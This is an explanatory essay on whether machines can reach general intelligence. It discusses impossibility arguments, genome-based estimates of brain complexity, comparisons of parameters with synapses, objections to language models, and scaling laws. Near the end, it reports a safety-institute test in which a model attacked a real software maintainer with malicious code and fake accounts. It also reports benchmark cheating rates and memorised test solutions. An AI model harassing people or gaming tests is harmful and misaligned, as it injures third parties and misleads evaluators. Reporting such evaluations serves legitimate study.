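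They put most weight on another property of complex systems, *non-ergodicity*. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who wins half the time loses money. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average, because a few have won enormous amounts, while the typical player has 52 cents.

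In machine learning, a network learns from a sample of cases, and the usual theory of how well it will do on new cases assumes that both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that if human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, the new cases never come from quite the same distribution, so success in training and testing guarantees nothing about later performance.

### Does non-ergodic mean impossible to model?

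The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely, so non-ergodicity alone cannot make a system impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, but they do not prove that the other properties make modelling impossible.

The lack of a guarantee also doesn't make failure certain. People too learn from a limited past, with no guarantee that the future will resemble it. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can nevertheless respond adequately "without any preparation", and that this ability is intelligence. But either the brain does this without an accurate predictive model of the world, in which case a machine might not need one, or the brain has a good enough model, in which case such models are possible.

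In *Why machines do not understand*, an earlier reply to a critic, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compared a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast. The comparison helps their opponents, because forecasts are useful without being complete.

Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, found a problem with the book's definition of complex systems as ones that nobody can model well enough for reliable technological predictions. That makes step 2 true almost by definition, but someone still has to show that the brain, or whatever part of its working matters for intelligence, is complex in this sense. Rapaport also noticed that complex systems "are algorithmic" according to a textbook the book cites for its account of them.

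He also complains that the book slides from "we do not know how" to "it cannot be done". Landgrebe and Smith say repeatedly that no *known* or *existing* mathematics can model the brain, but they also claim an impossibility like that of the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, by showing that such a program would lead to a contradiction. The book has no comparable proof, and instead cites the opinions of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Betting against success may still be sensible without a proof. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith said that success would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the calculus, and added "We are not holding our breath."

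### Matching a function or copying a brain

Even if nobody can model a brain, Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion follows only if building general intelligence requires such a model. Rapaport denies that it does. On his definitions, one system *simulates* another's behaviour if it computes the same function by any method, and *emulates* it if it also does so in the same way. He thinks most AI researchers need only simulation. They also do not have to match any particular person, because human abilities vary and a machine only has to fall within the human range.

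Rapaport also asks why the machine has to be so accurate. Landgrebe and Smith demand "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof" from self-driving cars, but human drivers have never been that reliable. A model has to leave things out to be usable. For example, a balloonist who tried to track every atom of gas would fly worse.

Landgrebe and Smith reply, in effect, that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to be working, since even a partial disturbance such as intoxication impairs it. The effect of intoxication is evidence about how brains produce intelligence, but it doesn't establish whether something else could produce it too. Similarly, a petrol car stops if its fuel line is blocked, but an electric car runs without one.

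Landgrebe and Smith also answer an argument from physics. According to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. They point out that the principle is a conjecture and that nobody could measure the starting state of some 10<sup>26</sup> particles. Both points are good, and the second rules out an exact copy in practice. But they add that even an exact simulation would only "reproduce one trajectory" of a non-ergodic system and could not predict an open environment. This concedes too much, because a living person also follows one trajectory and cannot predict an open environment, yet is generally intelligent.

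### Networks built without a theory of what they learn

Step 3 is ambiguous because a mathematical model may be one that a person worked out or one that training produced. Engineers do not choose the values of a neural network's parameters, and they usually cannot say what most of those values do. Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin making a similar point: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

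Landgrebe and Smith do consider this, but they hold that language models, which they call "implicit models", cannot capture a complex system any better than explicit equations can. They argue largely in reply to the universal approximation theorem, which says that a large enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. They correctly object that the theorem does not show that training will find the right parameters, and that it assumes a fixed function to approximate. So the theorem cannot prove that general intelligence is achievable. But their objections leave open whether training will succeed, and the way to find out is to train networks and test them.

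### The argument beside the AI of late 2026

Some of Landgrebe and Smith's earlier claims were specific enough to check. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they said that nobody could program a machine to master human dialogue "in its full generality", and that without this a machine could not have general intelligence. In their book, they added that it was impossible "to even begin to collect" the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. By July 2023 Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, although he denied that it understood anything, and language models have improved greatly since. The claim about "full generality" is still open to some dispute, because nobody can test every conversation, but the claim about data looks much less plausible now.

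In October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith argued that test scores exaggerate what models can do. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that OpenAI stopped using in February 2026. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently, and found that 59.4% had seriously flawed tests or descriptions. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Memorised solutions inflate scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which makes scores too low.

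Leading models solved about 23% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, a newer set that includes private code, when it came out in 2025. Similar models solved more than 70% of the older set. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems were also harder. They say that bad tests do not prove that an ability is missing, and they grant that language models are very effective at software engineering if people review the output carefully.

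They then predict that tests with fresh material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of text absent from their training. This was already false. By late 2026 AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and a proof that nobody had found could not have been in the training data. Landgrebe and Smith do not discuss these proofs. They could reply that mathematics has strict, stable rules, so they would expect machines to do well at it. That would fairly defend their claim about open-ended environments, but not the prediction as they wrote it.

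The second edition also adds material on practical intelligence, the largely unconscious know-how behind most of what people do. Landgrebe and Smith say that no relevant training data for it could ever exist. This claim needs further argument, because a robot can produce its own data by trying things and recording the results, though experiments will have to show how far that takes it.

### Allen's complexity brake

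Paul Allen, co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made a more modest argument in 2011. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected superhuman AI by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen thought the necessary software would have to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from some way of duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. He and Greaves argued that understanding would come slowly because of what they called the "complexity brake". Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes them as writing that evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular purpose, and that the closer scientists look, the more variation they find. They also argued that a map of the brain would not be enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports their comparison with birds, whose complete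 anatomy would not tell an engineer how to simulate flight.

The brain's complexity does seem to slow progress in neuroscience. It is much less of an obstacle to building an equivalent from scratch, because training a network does not require a theory of the cortex. Building from scratch is closest to what the makers of language models did.

Kurzweil replied that the brain's design is much more compact than the brain itself. He had argued this for years, based on the size of the human genome.

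### The genome calculation

Each position in the genome holds one of four chemical letters, which takes 2 bits to record. Listing the brain's connections would require naming a target neuron for every synapse, and picking one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits. The table includes *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, for comparison.

| What one records | Number of items | Bits per item | Total |
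|---|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 3.1 billion base pairs | 2 | 775 megabytes |
| Target of every human synapse | 100 trillion synapses | 36 | 450 terabytes |
| The same, if each neuron could reach only its 10,000 nearest neighbours | 100 trillion synapses | 13.3 | 166 terabytes |
| Worm genome | 100 million base pairs | 2 | 25 megabytes |
| Whether each worm neuron connects to each other one | 91,204 pairs | 1 | 11 kilobytes |

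The worm's genome has room to list the worm's neural wiring about 2,000 times. A list of the human brain's wiring would be about 580,000 times too long to fit in the human genome, and still more than 200,000 times too long if neurons connected only to their neighbours. That list would also leave out the strength of each synapse and anything the dendrites compute.

The genome therefore cannot contain a wiring diagram of the human brain, so it must contain something more like a recipe, which is far simpler than the product. A short rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Development applies such rules billions of times. Learning then adjusts the result and adds knowledge that nobody inherits, such as a vocabulary or the layout of a city.

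A newborn's brain is enormously complex when measured by its number of connections, but its inherited design may have a shorter description than many computer programs. A short program alone is therefore no reason to rule out general intelligence in a machine. But the inherited design might work only because it produces such a large network, so the calculation does not show that a small network would be enough.

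Kurzweil went further and estimated how much software the recipe amounts to. He compressed the genome to about 50 million bytes by removing repetition, assigned half of that to the brain, and arrived at a million lines of code. His figures are rough, since he had put the whole compressed genome at 23 million bytes in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. A short program can also be very hard to find, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find this one. But it did so without any model of the brain, which counts against the idea that only an adequate model can lead to intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that evolution worked with living cells and not with algorithms.

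### The cell that reads the genome

The biologist PZ Myers attacked Kurzweil's calculation in 2010, a year before the exchange with Allen. He wrote in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the genome "is not the program; it's the data". He argued that the program is development, in which genes, cells and their surroundings all affect one another. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids, which Kurzweil's method would reduce to about 12 bytes. Biologists could not work out what it does from its sequence and had to find out by experiment how it interacts with other proteins. In a second post, Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), Myers added that individual neurons differ in important ways that the genome does not specify.

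Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) separates two questions. One is whether anyone could work out how the brain is built by reading the genome, and both men agreed that nobody could. The other is whether the genome's size limits how complex the brain's design can be.

Myers is partly right about size. How short a description can be depends on what reads it, and DNA builds nothing on its own. A computer program that grew a brain from a genome would also have to describe the egg cell, the conditions in the womb and the relevant chemistry, so it could be far longer than a million lines. But it would have to describe these only once, not once for every synapse. A fertilised egg has no neurons and no list of their connections, so it cannot supply the missing 450 terabytes. Much of the remaining detail comes from chance, which is one reason why even identical twins have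 different brains. This random detail makes a full description of a brain longer, but it is not part of the design.

Myers also said that nobody could yet predict a protein's shape from its sequence, and called this an essential first step. In 2020 AlphaFold, a neural network from DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments do. It had learned from known structures. Predicting a shape is much easier than simulating development, but here too a trained network succeeded before anyone could fully explain how proteins fold.

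### Zador's genomic bottleneck

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) used nearly the same figures for a different purpose. He calculated that listing the brain's connections would take 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, and called the mismatch with the genome the "genomic bottleneck". Kurzweil had taken the small genome as a sign that the brain would be easier to reproduce than people thought, but Zador took it as a sign of how much evolution had packed into a few wiring rules. A colt can walk within hours and a spider is born ready to hunt, so neither can have learned its skills from thousands of examples. He suggested that a small genome favours general rules, which are more likely to work in new situations.

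Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested part of this idea with artificial networks:

1. They partly trained a network with 636,010 parameters to recognise handwritten digits.
2. They gave each of its units a short binary label, and trained much smaller "genomic" networks to predict the strength of a connection from the labels of the two units it joined.
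3. They rebuilt the large network from these predictions, trained it a little more, and repeated the cycle 500 times.

Genomic networks with only 1,973 parameters in total eventually produced a large network that correctly identified 94% of new digits before any further training, compared with 98% for ordinary training from a random start. Genomic networks with 613 parameters produced one that identified 79%. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, the large network did no better than guessing, so its success depended on the specific pattern of connections.

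This shows that a short recipe can produce a much larger network that works from the start. But the 1,973 parameters encode only about 320 times as many, whereas the genome and the brain differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands. Recognising digits is also a very narrow skill. In a similar experiment with colour photographs, the networks started out better but did not learn faster, although Zador had hoped they would.

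Zador also concluded that "only a machine structured similarly to a brain" can do what people do. He argued that what we call general intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities, and compared machines to a plane, which is faster than a bird but cannot dive into the water to catch a fish. The bottleneck does not support his conclusion, because evolution found one compact set of rules but other sets might also work. Zador wrote in 2019 that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models have since gone far beyond that level, with an architecture that owes little to the cortex. His other examples, such as building a nest, stalking prey and loading a dishwasher, support his argument better, because they depend on controlling a body, which evolution has been refining for much longer than language.

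## Large language models with fewer connections than a brain

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who had helped to make modern neural networks possible, estimated that the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion connections (Hamilton, 2023, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*). A human brain has about 100 trillion, yet Hinton said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), he said this suggested that the chatbot had "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

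Hinton started from what the machine knew instead of how many connections it had, and so reached the opposite of the usual conclusion. If it knew more than a person while having a hundredth as many connections, it had to be using them more efficiently, and a larger machine of the same type might do better still. Rosenblatt had reasoned similarly about the perceptron.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds. An encyclopaedia also contains more facts than any person knows, and many of our synapses are used for seeing and moving, not for storing facts. Language models also get far more experience than people do. Hinton made this last point on StarTalk (2026), where he said that brains and language models are "solving slightly different problems". A person lives for 2 or 3 billion seconds and so has tens of thousands of connections for every second of experience. A language model has about 1%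 as many connections and thousands of times more experience, so it has to fit a great deal of knowledge into each connection.

His figure of "thousands" is about right for language. Someone who listened to speech at 150 words a minute, 16 hours a day for 63 years, would hear about 3.3 billion words. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and even 10 trillion tokens would be more than 2,000 times as many words.

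This is a weakness if general intelligence means learning efficiently from little experience, as Chollet thinks. But a speaker on a panel at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines argued that people had wrongly compared an MIT undergraduate, who already knows a lot, with a network that starts from nothing. If a trained language model and the undergraduate both get a few examples of a new task, the difference in efficiency is much smaller.

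### How large the models of 2026 are

Hinton's figure for GPT-4 was an outsider's estimate, because OpenAI has not published the model's number of connections. Another widely repeated estimate was 1.8 trillion. Before the model came out, a chart on social media put the number at 100 trillion, which would have matched the brain. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed the chart as nonsense. Anyone judging GPT-4 by its size could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which rumour they had heard.

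Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive models. Reported counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks this probably understates growth because some figures are missing. The computing power used in training, which outsiders can estimate, has kept rising.

Several companies do publish the sizes of models that anyone can download. The largest is Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, which had 2.8 trillion parameters when it came out in July 2026 (Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) called it the world's largest open-source model). Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, gives the figures for a French competitor, and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts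 Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several Chinese models:

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters active for each token | Brain's synapses (100 trillion) divided by total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 149 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 96 |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 100 |
| LongCat-2.0 (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 33 to 56 billion | 63 |
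| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 36 |

The Royal Society of Biology calculates that the brain has 600 trillion synapses, which would be 214 times as many connections as Kimi K3 has. The brain has far more connections than the model on any of the usual estimates.

The numbers in the third column are so much smaller than those in the second because all these models use a design called mixture-of-experts. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that some layers contain many small networks, the "experts", and a routing function sends each token to only a few of them. Kimi K2 has 384 experts in such a layer and uses eight for each token. The routing can be very simple. In the first few layers of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a fixed formula picks the experts from the token's identification number, so the same token always goes to the same experts.

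The total parameter count is a better measure of how much a model can store, and the active count is a better measure of how much work it does on each token. Comparing only the active parameters with all of the brain's synapses makes Kimi K3 look 27 times smaller than it is. Most neurons in the cortex are also silent at any given moment, but the brain's total includes their synapses.

### Parameters, synapses and copies

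Most parameters, like synapses, set the strength of a connection, and the two may hold similar amounts of information. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated that synapses in a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory, come in about 26 distinguishable strengths, which is 4.7 bits each. Parameters usually take up 4 to 16 bits.

A synapse's effect varies with its place on the dendrite and with recent activity, and it can keep changing throughout life, whereas a model's parameter is a single number that normally stays fixed after training.

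But a transformer applies the same parameters to every token in a text, whereas a synapse joins one particular pair of cells. Building Kimi K3 out of physical wires, with separate wires for each token, would take about 104 trillion connections for a text of only 1,000 tokens. The parameter count also excludes the temporary connections created by the transformer's attention mechanism, which calculates for each text how strongly every position should influence the others.

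The speed at which connections are used also matters. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that the model outputs 62 tokens a second, so it uses active parameters a total of about 6.4 trillion times a second. If an average synapse carries one signal a second, the brain's synapses carry a total of 100 trillion signals a second.

| What one counts | Kimi K3 | Human brain | Brain divided by model |
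|---|---|---|---|
| Stored connections | 2.8 trillion | 100 trillion | 36 |
| Connections used for one token, against all synapses | 104 billion | 100 trillion | 960 |
| Uses of a connection per second | 6.4 trillion | 100 trillion | 16 |
| Separate wires needed for 1,000 tokens | 104 trillion | 100 trillion | 1 |

These figures are rough, but even with exact figures we would not know which row to use. Von Neumann's comparisons of computers with brains had the same problem.

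Counting connections becomes harder still when many copies of a model work together. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If they were all copies of one model with a trillion parameters, together they would have 10,000 trillion connections in use, 100 times as many as a brain. But the copies would have identical parameters, so there would still be only a trillion different connections, and a single stored set can serve many copies at once.

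A philosopher commenting on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* thinks this sort of difficulty rules out an intelligent language model. The commenter argues that something has to be a definite thing before it can be intelligent, and that there is no natural way to decide whether two conversations with GPT-5 involve one thing or two. This is a good reason to be careful about what one is testing, but one can specify it, for example as one copy with a web browser and an hour to work. The 10,000 agents worked a combined 880,000 hours, or about 100 years, so it would be fairer to compare them with a large research institute than with one mathematician.

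### "It is just predicting the next word"

A more common objection than the one about size is that language models only predict the next word and therefore cannot be thinking or understanding. Critics base this on how a model generates text. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Hinton told CBS News that this was "crazy", because "you have to be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately." To predict what comes after "4,817 times 3,926 is", a system has to multiply, unless it has memorised the answer. To predict the next line of a new proof, it has to work out what follows from the previous lines. But Hinton's argument is about very accurate predictors, and a less accurate one might rely on superficial patterns. Only testing can show how far a particular model does so.

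Buckner, who coined "anthropofabulation", and the philosopher Raphaël Millière call the critics' mistake the "redescription fallacy". In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), they describe it as concluding that a system lacks a mental capacity merely because one can also describe its operations in less impressive terms. The same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers hitting strings. To argue from such a description, critics have to show that a system that fits it could not have the capacity.

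Minsky and Papert proved that there are things perceptrons cannot compute. Nobody has proved a similar limit for next-word prediction, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because the phrase mostly describes the form of the output. Any text, including a correct proof or a good novel, can be written one token at a time.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, make a similar case against "Justaism", the habit of saying that language models are "just" something. They point out that one could describe people as "just next-child producers", since natural selection favoured whatever led to more surviving descendants. That simple criterion produced the human brain, so a simple training objective does not necessarily produce a simple system. They add that it is now often wrong to say that models learn only to predict the next token.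 Developers usually train them further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass automatic checks.

If cognition is by definition something only humans have, then the claim that a language model is "just a machine" is valid but uninteresting. Biologists used to make much the same claim about animals, and they learned more after they stopped making it.

Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that answering a bad argument against thinking machines does not support the claim that machines can think. They also say that their criticism does not apply to researchers who identify specific failures or give a theory of what is missing.

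### Better versions of the objection

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, whom Hussain and colleagues name as serious critics, gave such a theory in 2020. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, and illustrated this with a thought experiment about a very clever octopus. Two people are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of them. It can handle small talk, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so Bender and Koller thought it would have nothing useful to say.

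This objection, unlike "it is just predicting the next word", leads to a prediction about what a system will be unable to do. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, which is some evidence against the objection. But the comparison is not quite fair to Bender and Koller, because their octopus learned from only two people's messages, while a language model was trained on many people's advice about bears and sticks. Many current models are also trained on images and video, so they no longer learn from form alone in Bender and Koller's sense.

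Another version is that language models only interpolate, meaning they fill in the gaps between examples they have seen and fail outside them. In the Leiter Reports discussion, a philosopher who has written with Millière replies that it is hard to say what this means for a language model. Suppose each case has 1,000 independent features, and a new case has a 99% chance of falling within the range already seen for any one of them. The chance that it falls within the range for all 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. Nearly every new case requires extrapolation in this sense, and models plainly do not fail at nearly every new case.

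The most serious version, and the one that best survives the models' recent successes, is about how much we can infer from a test result. We trust an exam because of what we know about the people who take it. A person who passes the bar exam can almost certainly also follow a simple instruction and notice an obvious mistake, so nobody tests for these abilities. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, often including material much like the exam, so it may pass without having them. Deep Blue was excellent at chess but lacked the other abilities that usually go with chess skill in people, and language models might be skilled with words in the same way.

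Tech Policy Press' *The illusion of AGI or what language models can do without thought* makes a related but blunter complaint, accusing the AI industry of using language "to forge the evidence" of thought. If a company trains a machine to sound intelligent, sounding intelligent becomes weaker evidence that it is. This is a good reason to prefer tests that require more than sounding right, such as writing programs that have to run, but not to ignore behaviour altogether.

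### The dispute in *Nature*

In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that artificial general intelligence had already arrived (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They started from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Their central argument, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is that we should judge machines as we judge other people, whose intelligence we infer "from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" without looking inside their heads.

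Johnson, in an article for the university, describes three levels of evidence that they considered:

- The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In an experiment of March 2025, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- The expert level requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
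- The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They concluded that leading models had reached the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. They also listed things general intelligence does not require. A machine need not be perfect or have mastered every field, since no person meets either standard. It need not have a body, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. It also need not learn quickly, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year.

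The argument's great merit is that it applies one standard to people and machines. Its point about examinations is weak. We can infer a lot from a few hours of a person's behaviour because we already know what people are like. We have much less experience of language models, so they need more tests, and more varied ones, than a person would, but some number of tests might still be enough.

One commenter at Daily Nous noted that some human tasks involve controlling a body, and thought it inconsistent to define general intelligence by what humans can do and then call it an anthropocentric bias to expect bodily control. Another thought the researchers were too quick to say that intelligence does not require forming one's own goals. *Turing cycles* (2026) complains that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term with its own history. These are fair criticisms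 of the definition, but none shows that the models cannot do the tasks in question.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that Block's lookup table could give all the right answers without being intelligent. How a system produces its answers is therefore relevant, and so is whether it is human. Maudlin compared this to buying fruit. We normally recognise fruit at a glance, but if we knew many people were making imitation fruit, a glance would no longer be enough.

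Maudlin is right that we should use all the evidence we have, including structure, but his fruit example supports his conclusion less than he suggests. If we suspect that a piece of fruit is an imitation, we can cut it open and taste it, and a piece that passes every test we can think of is probably fruit. Maudlin also said that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

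#### The reply that we know how the models work

Vannacci's letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (2026), argued that the comparison between language models and people is unequal. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, and our concept of intelligence comes from it, so we have no other explanation for what people do. But people built language models and know their operating principle, "statistical optimization of token prediction", which in Vannacci's view explains the models' behaviour without any need for intelligence. On this view, establishing artificial general intelligence would require showing that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for what it does.

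No computer could meet this requirement. Everything a computer does follows from its hardware, its program and its inputs, so its mechanism accounts fully for its behaviour. Vannacci says artificial general intelligence is possible in principle, but this standard would rule it out. The standard would also disqualify people once neuroscientists explained the brain, as would the reaction Turing described, of finding any method a machine uses "rather base".

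The known principle also explains less than Vannacci suggests. Hinton told CBS News that people designed only the learning algorithm, which he compared to designing the principle of evolution. The algorithm then produced networks whose workings nobody fully understands. Someone who knows only that a model was trained to predict tokens cannot tell whether it can multiply large numbers or prove a theorem. Similarly, someone who understood only natural selection would know why brains exist but almost nothing about how they do arithmetic.

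The letter is still useful because knowing how a model was built suggests other explanations for a good answer, especially that the model saw the answer during training. Researchers should rule these out before giving the model credit, and they often can.

#### The reply that approximation is not intelligence

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an extended version of their own reply in *Nature*, accused Chen and colleagues of confusing "increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations" with intelligence. They gave several kinds of evidence:

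- **Misleading tests.** Companies sometimes train models on the tests themselves or on very similar material. In a medical study, models stayed accurate when important information was missing, but became unstable after small changes to the questions.
- **Different processes.** In the 1960s pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had not seen before, but this did not show that they could reason flexibly. In a more recent experiment, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable. But where the evidence was mixed, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers.
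- **Small economic effects.** One economist estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years.
- **Missing abilities.** Models had no lasting goals, struggled with long chains of reasoning and relied on people to set tasks and correct mistakes.

The slogan that statistical approximation is not general intelligence is another redescription. A system that approximated what intelligent people do well enough, in situations nobody prepared it for, would be hard to distinguish from an intelligent one. The evidence is much stronger. Overconfidence is a real defect, and the medical study tested whether models can cope with unfamiliar versions of a problem, which is part of general intelligence. The economic forecast is weaker evidence because it depends on both what the technology can do and how quickly firms adopt it.

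Some of this evidence also concerned models that are now out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted the AI proofs that had solved some of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems by early 2026. They reasonably said that these proofs mostly recombined existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the models' failures

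Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

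This avoids most of the usual worries about tests. Claude could not have memorised the proof, because nobody had found one in 167 years. A proof checker's result does not depend on how fluent or confident an argument sounds. Nobody could say that mathematicians had overlooked the problem.

The proof was not entirely Claude's work, however. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". One proof, however difficult, is also only one kind of achievement. Unlike Deep Blue, Claude is a general-purpose model, which also writes software, answers medical questions and discusses novels.

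The proof alone cannot refute premise 3, because Anthropic has not said how many parameters the model has. If it had more than 100 trillion, it would have at least as many connections as a brain. Kimi K3 is a better test, since its size is public. When it came out, it was just behind the leading closed models on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. So a model with one thirty-sixth as many connections as a brain can do much of what the best public models could do in the summer of 2026.

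Those models also fail in ways that are strange by human standards. R&D World reports a complaint that models can solve complex mathematical problems while struggling with "some very dumb problems". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's term "savant" for AI that is superhuman in some areas and far below human ability in others. Long tasks are also difficult for models. According to Mozilla, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fails half the time on tasks that take a person about 12 hours.

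A large language model can make the right judgement and still fail to act on it, which is more troubling than a wrong answer. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with its usual safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the situation, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

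Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), a set of 25 test scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A high rate makes a model's successes harder to trust, but it does not show that the model is unintelligent, because cheating can take considerable ability.

People are uneven too. A brilliant mathematician may be hopeless at cooking, and many people do things they know are wrong. The models' unevenness is more of a problem because nobody can yet predict very well where the gaps will be. The case for calling the models generally intelligent is weaker if the gaps are wide, common and in tasks that most people find easy. Researchers can test more tasks to find out whether they are, and would need to do so whether a model had a trillion connections or 100 trillion.

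## Small networks and how much size general ability needs

It is hard to compare a language model with a brain because a parameter is not quite equivalent to a synapse. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing artificial networks with each other. They train the same kind of network in many sizes and measure what the extra parameters add.

### Scaling laws

The usual measurement is a network's *loss* on text it has not seen. For each token, the loss is the natural logarithm of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A network that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and better predictors have lower losses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that progress in this kind of prediction is key to understanding progress in AI generally.

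In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 networks, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They summarised the results in a formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little data.

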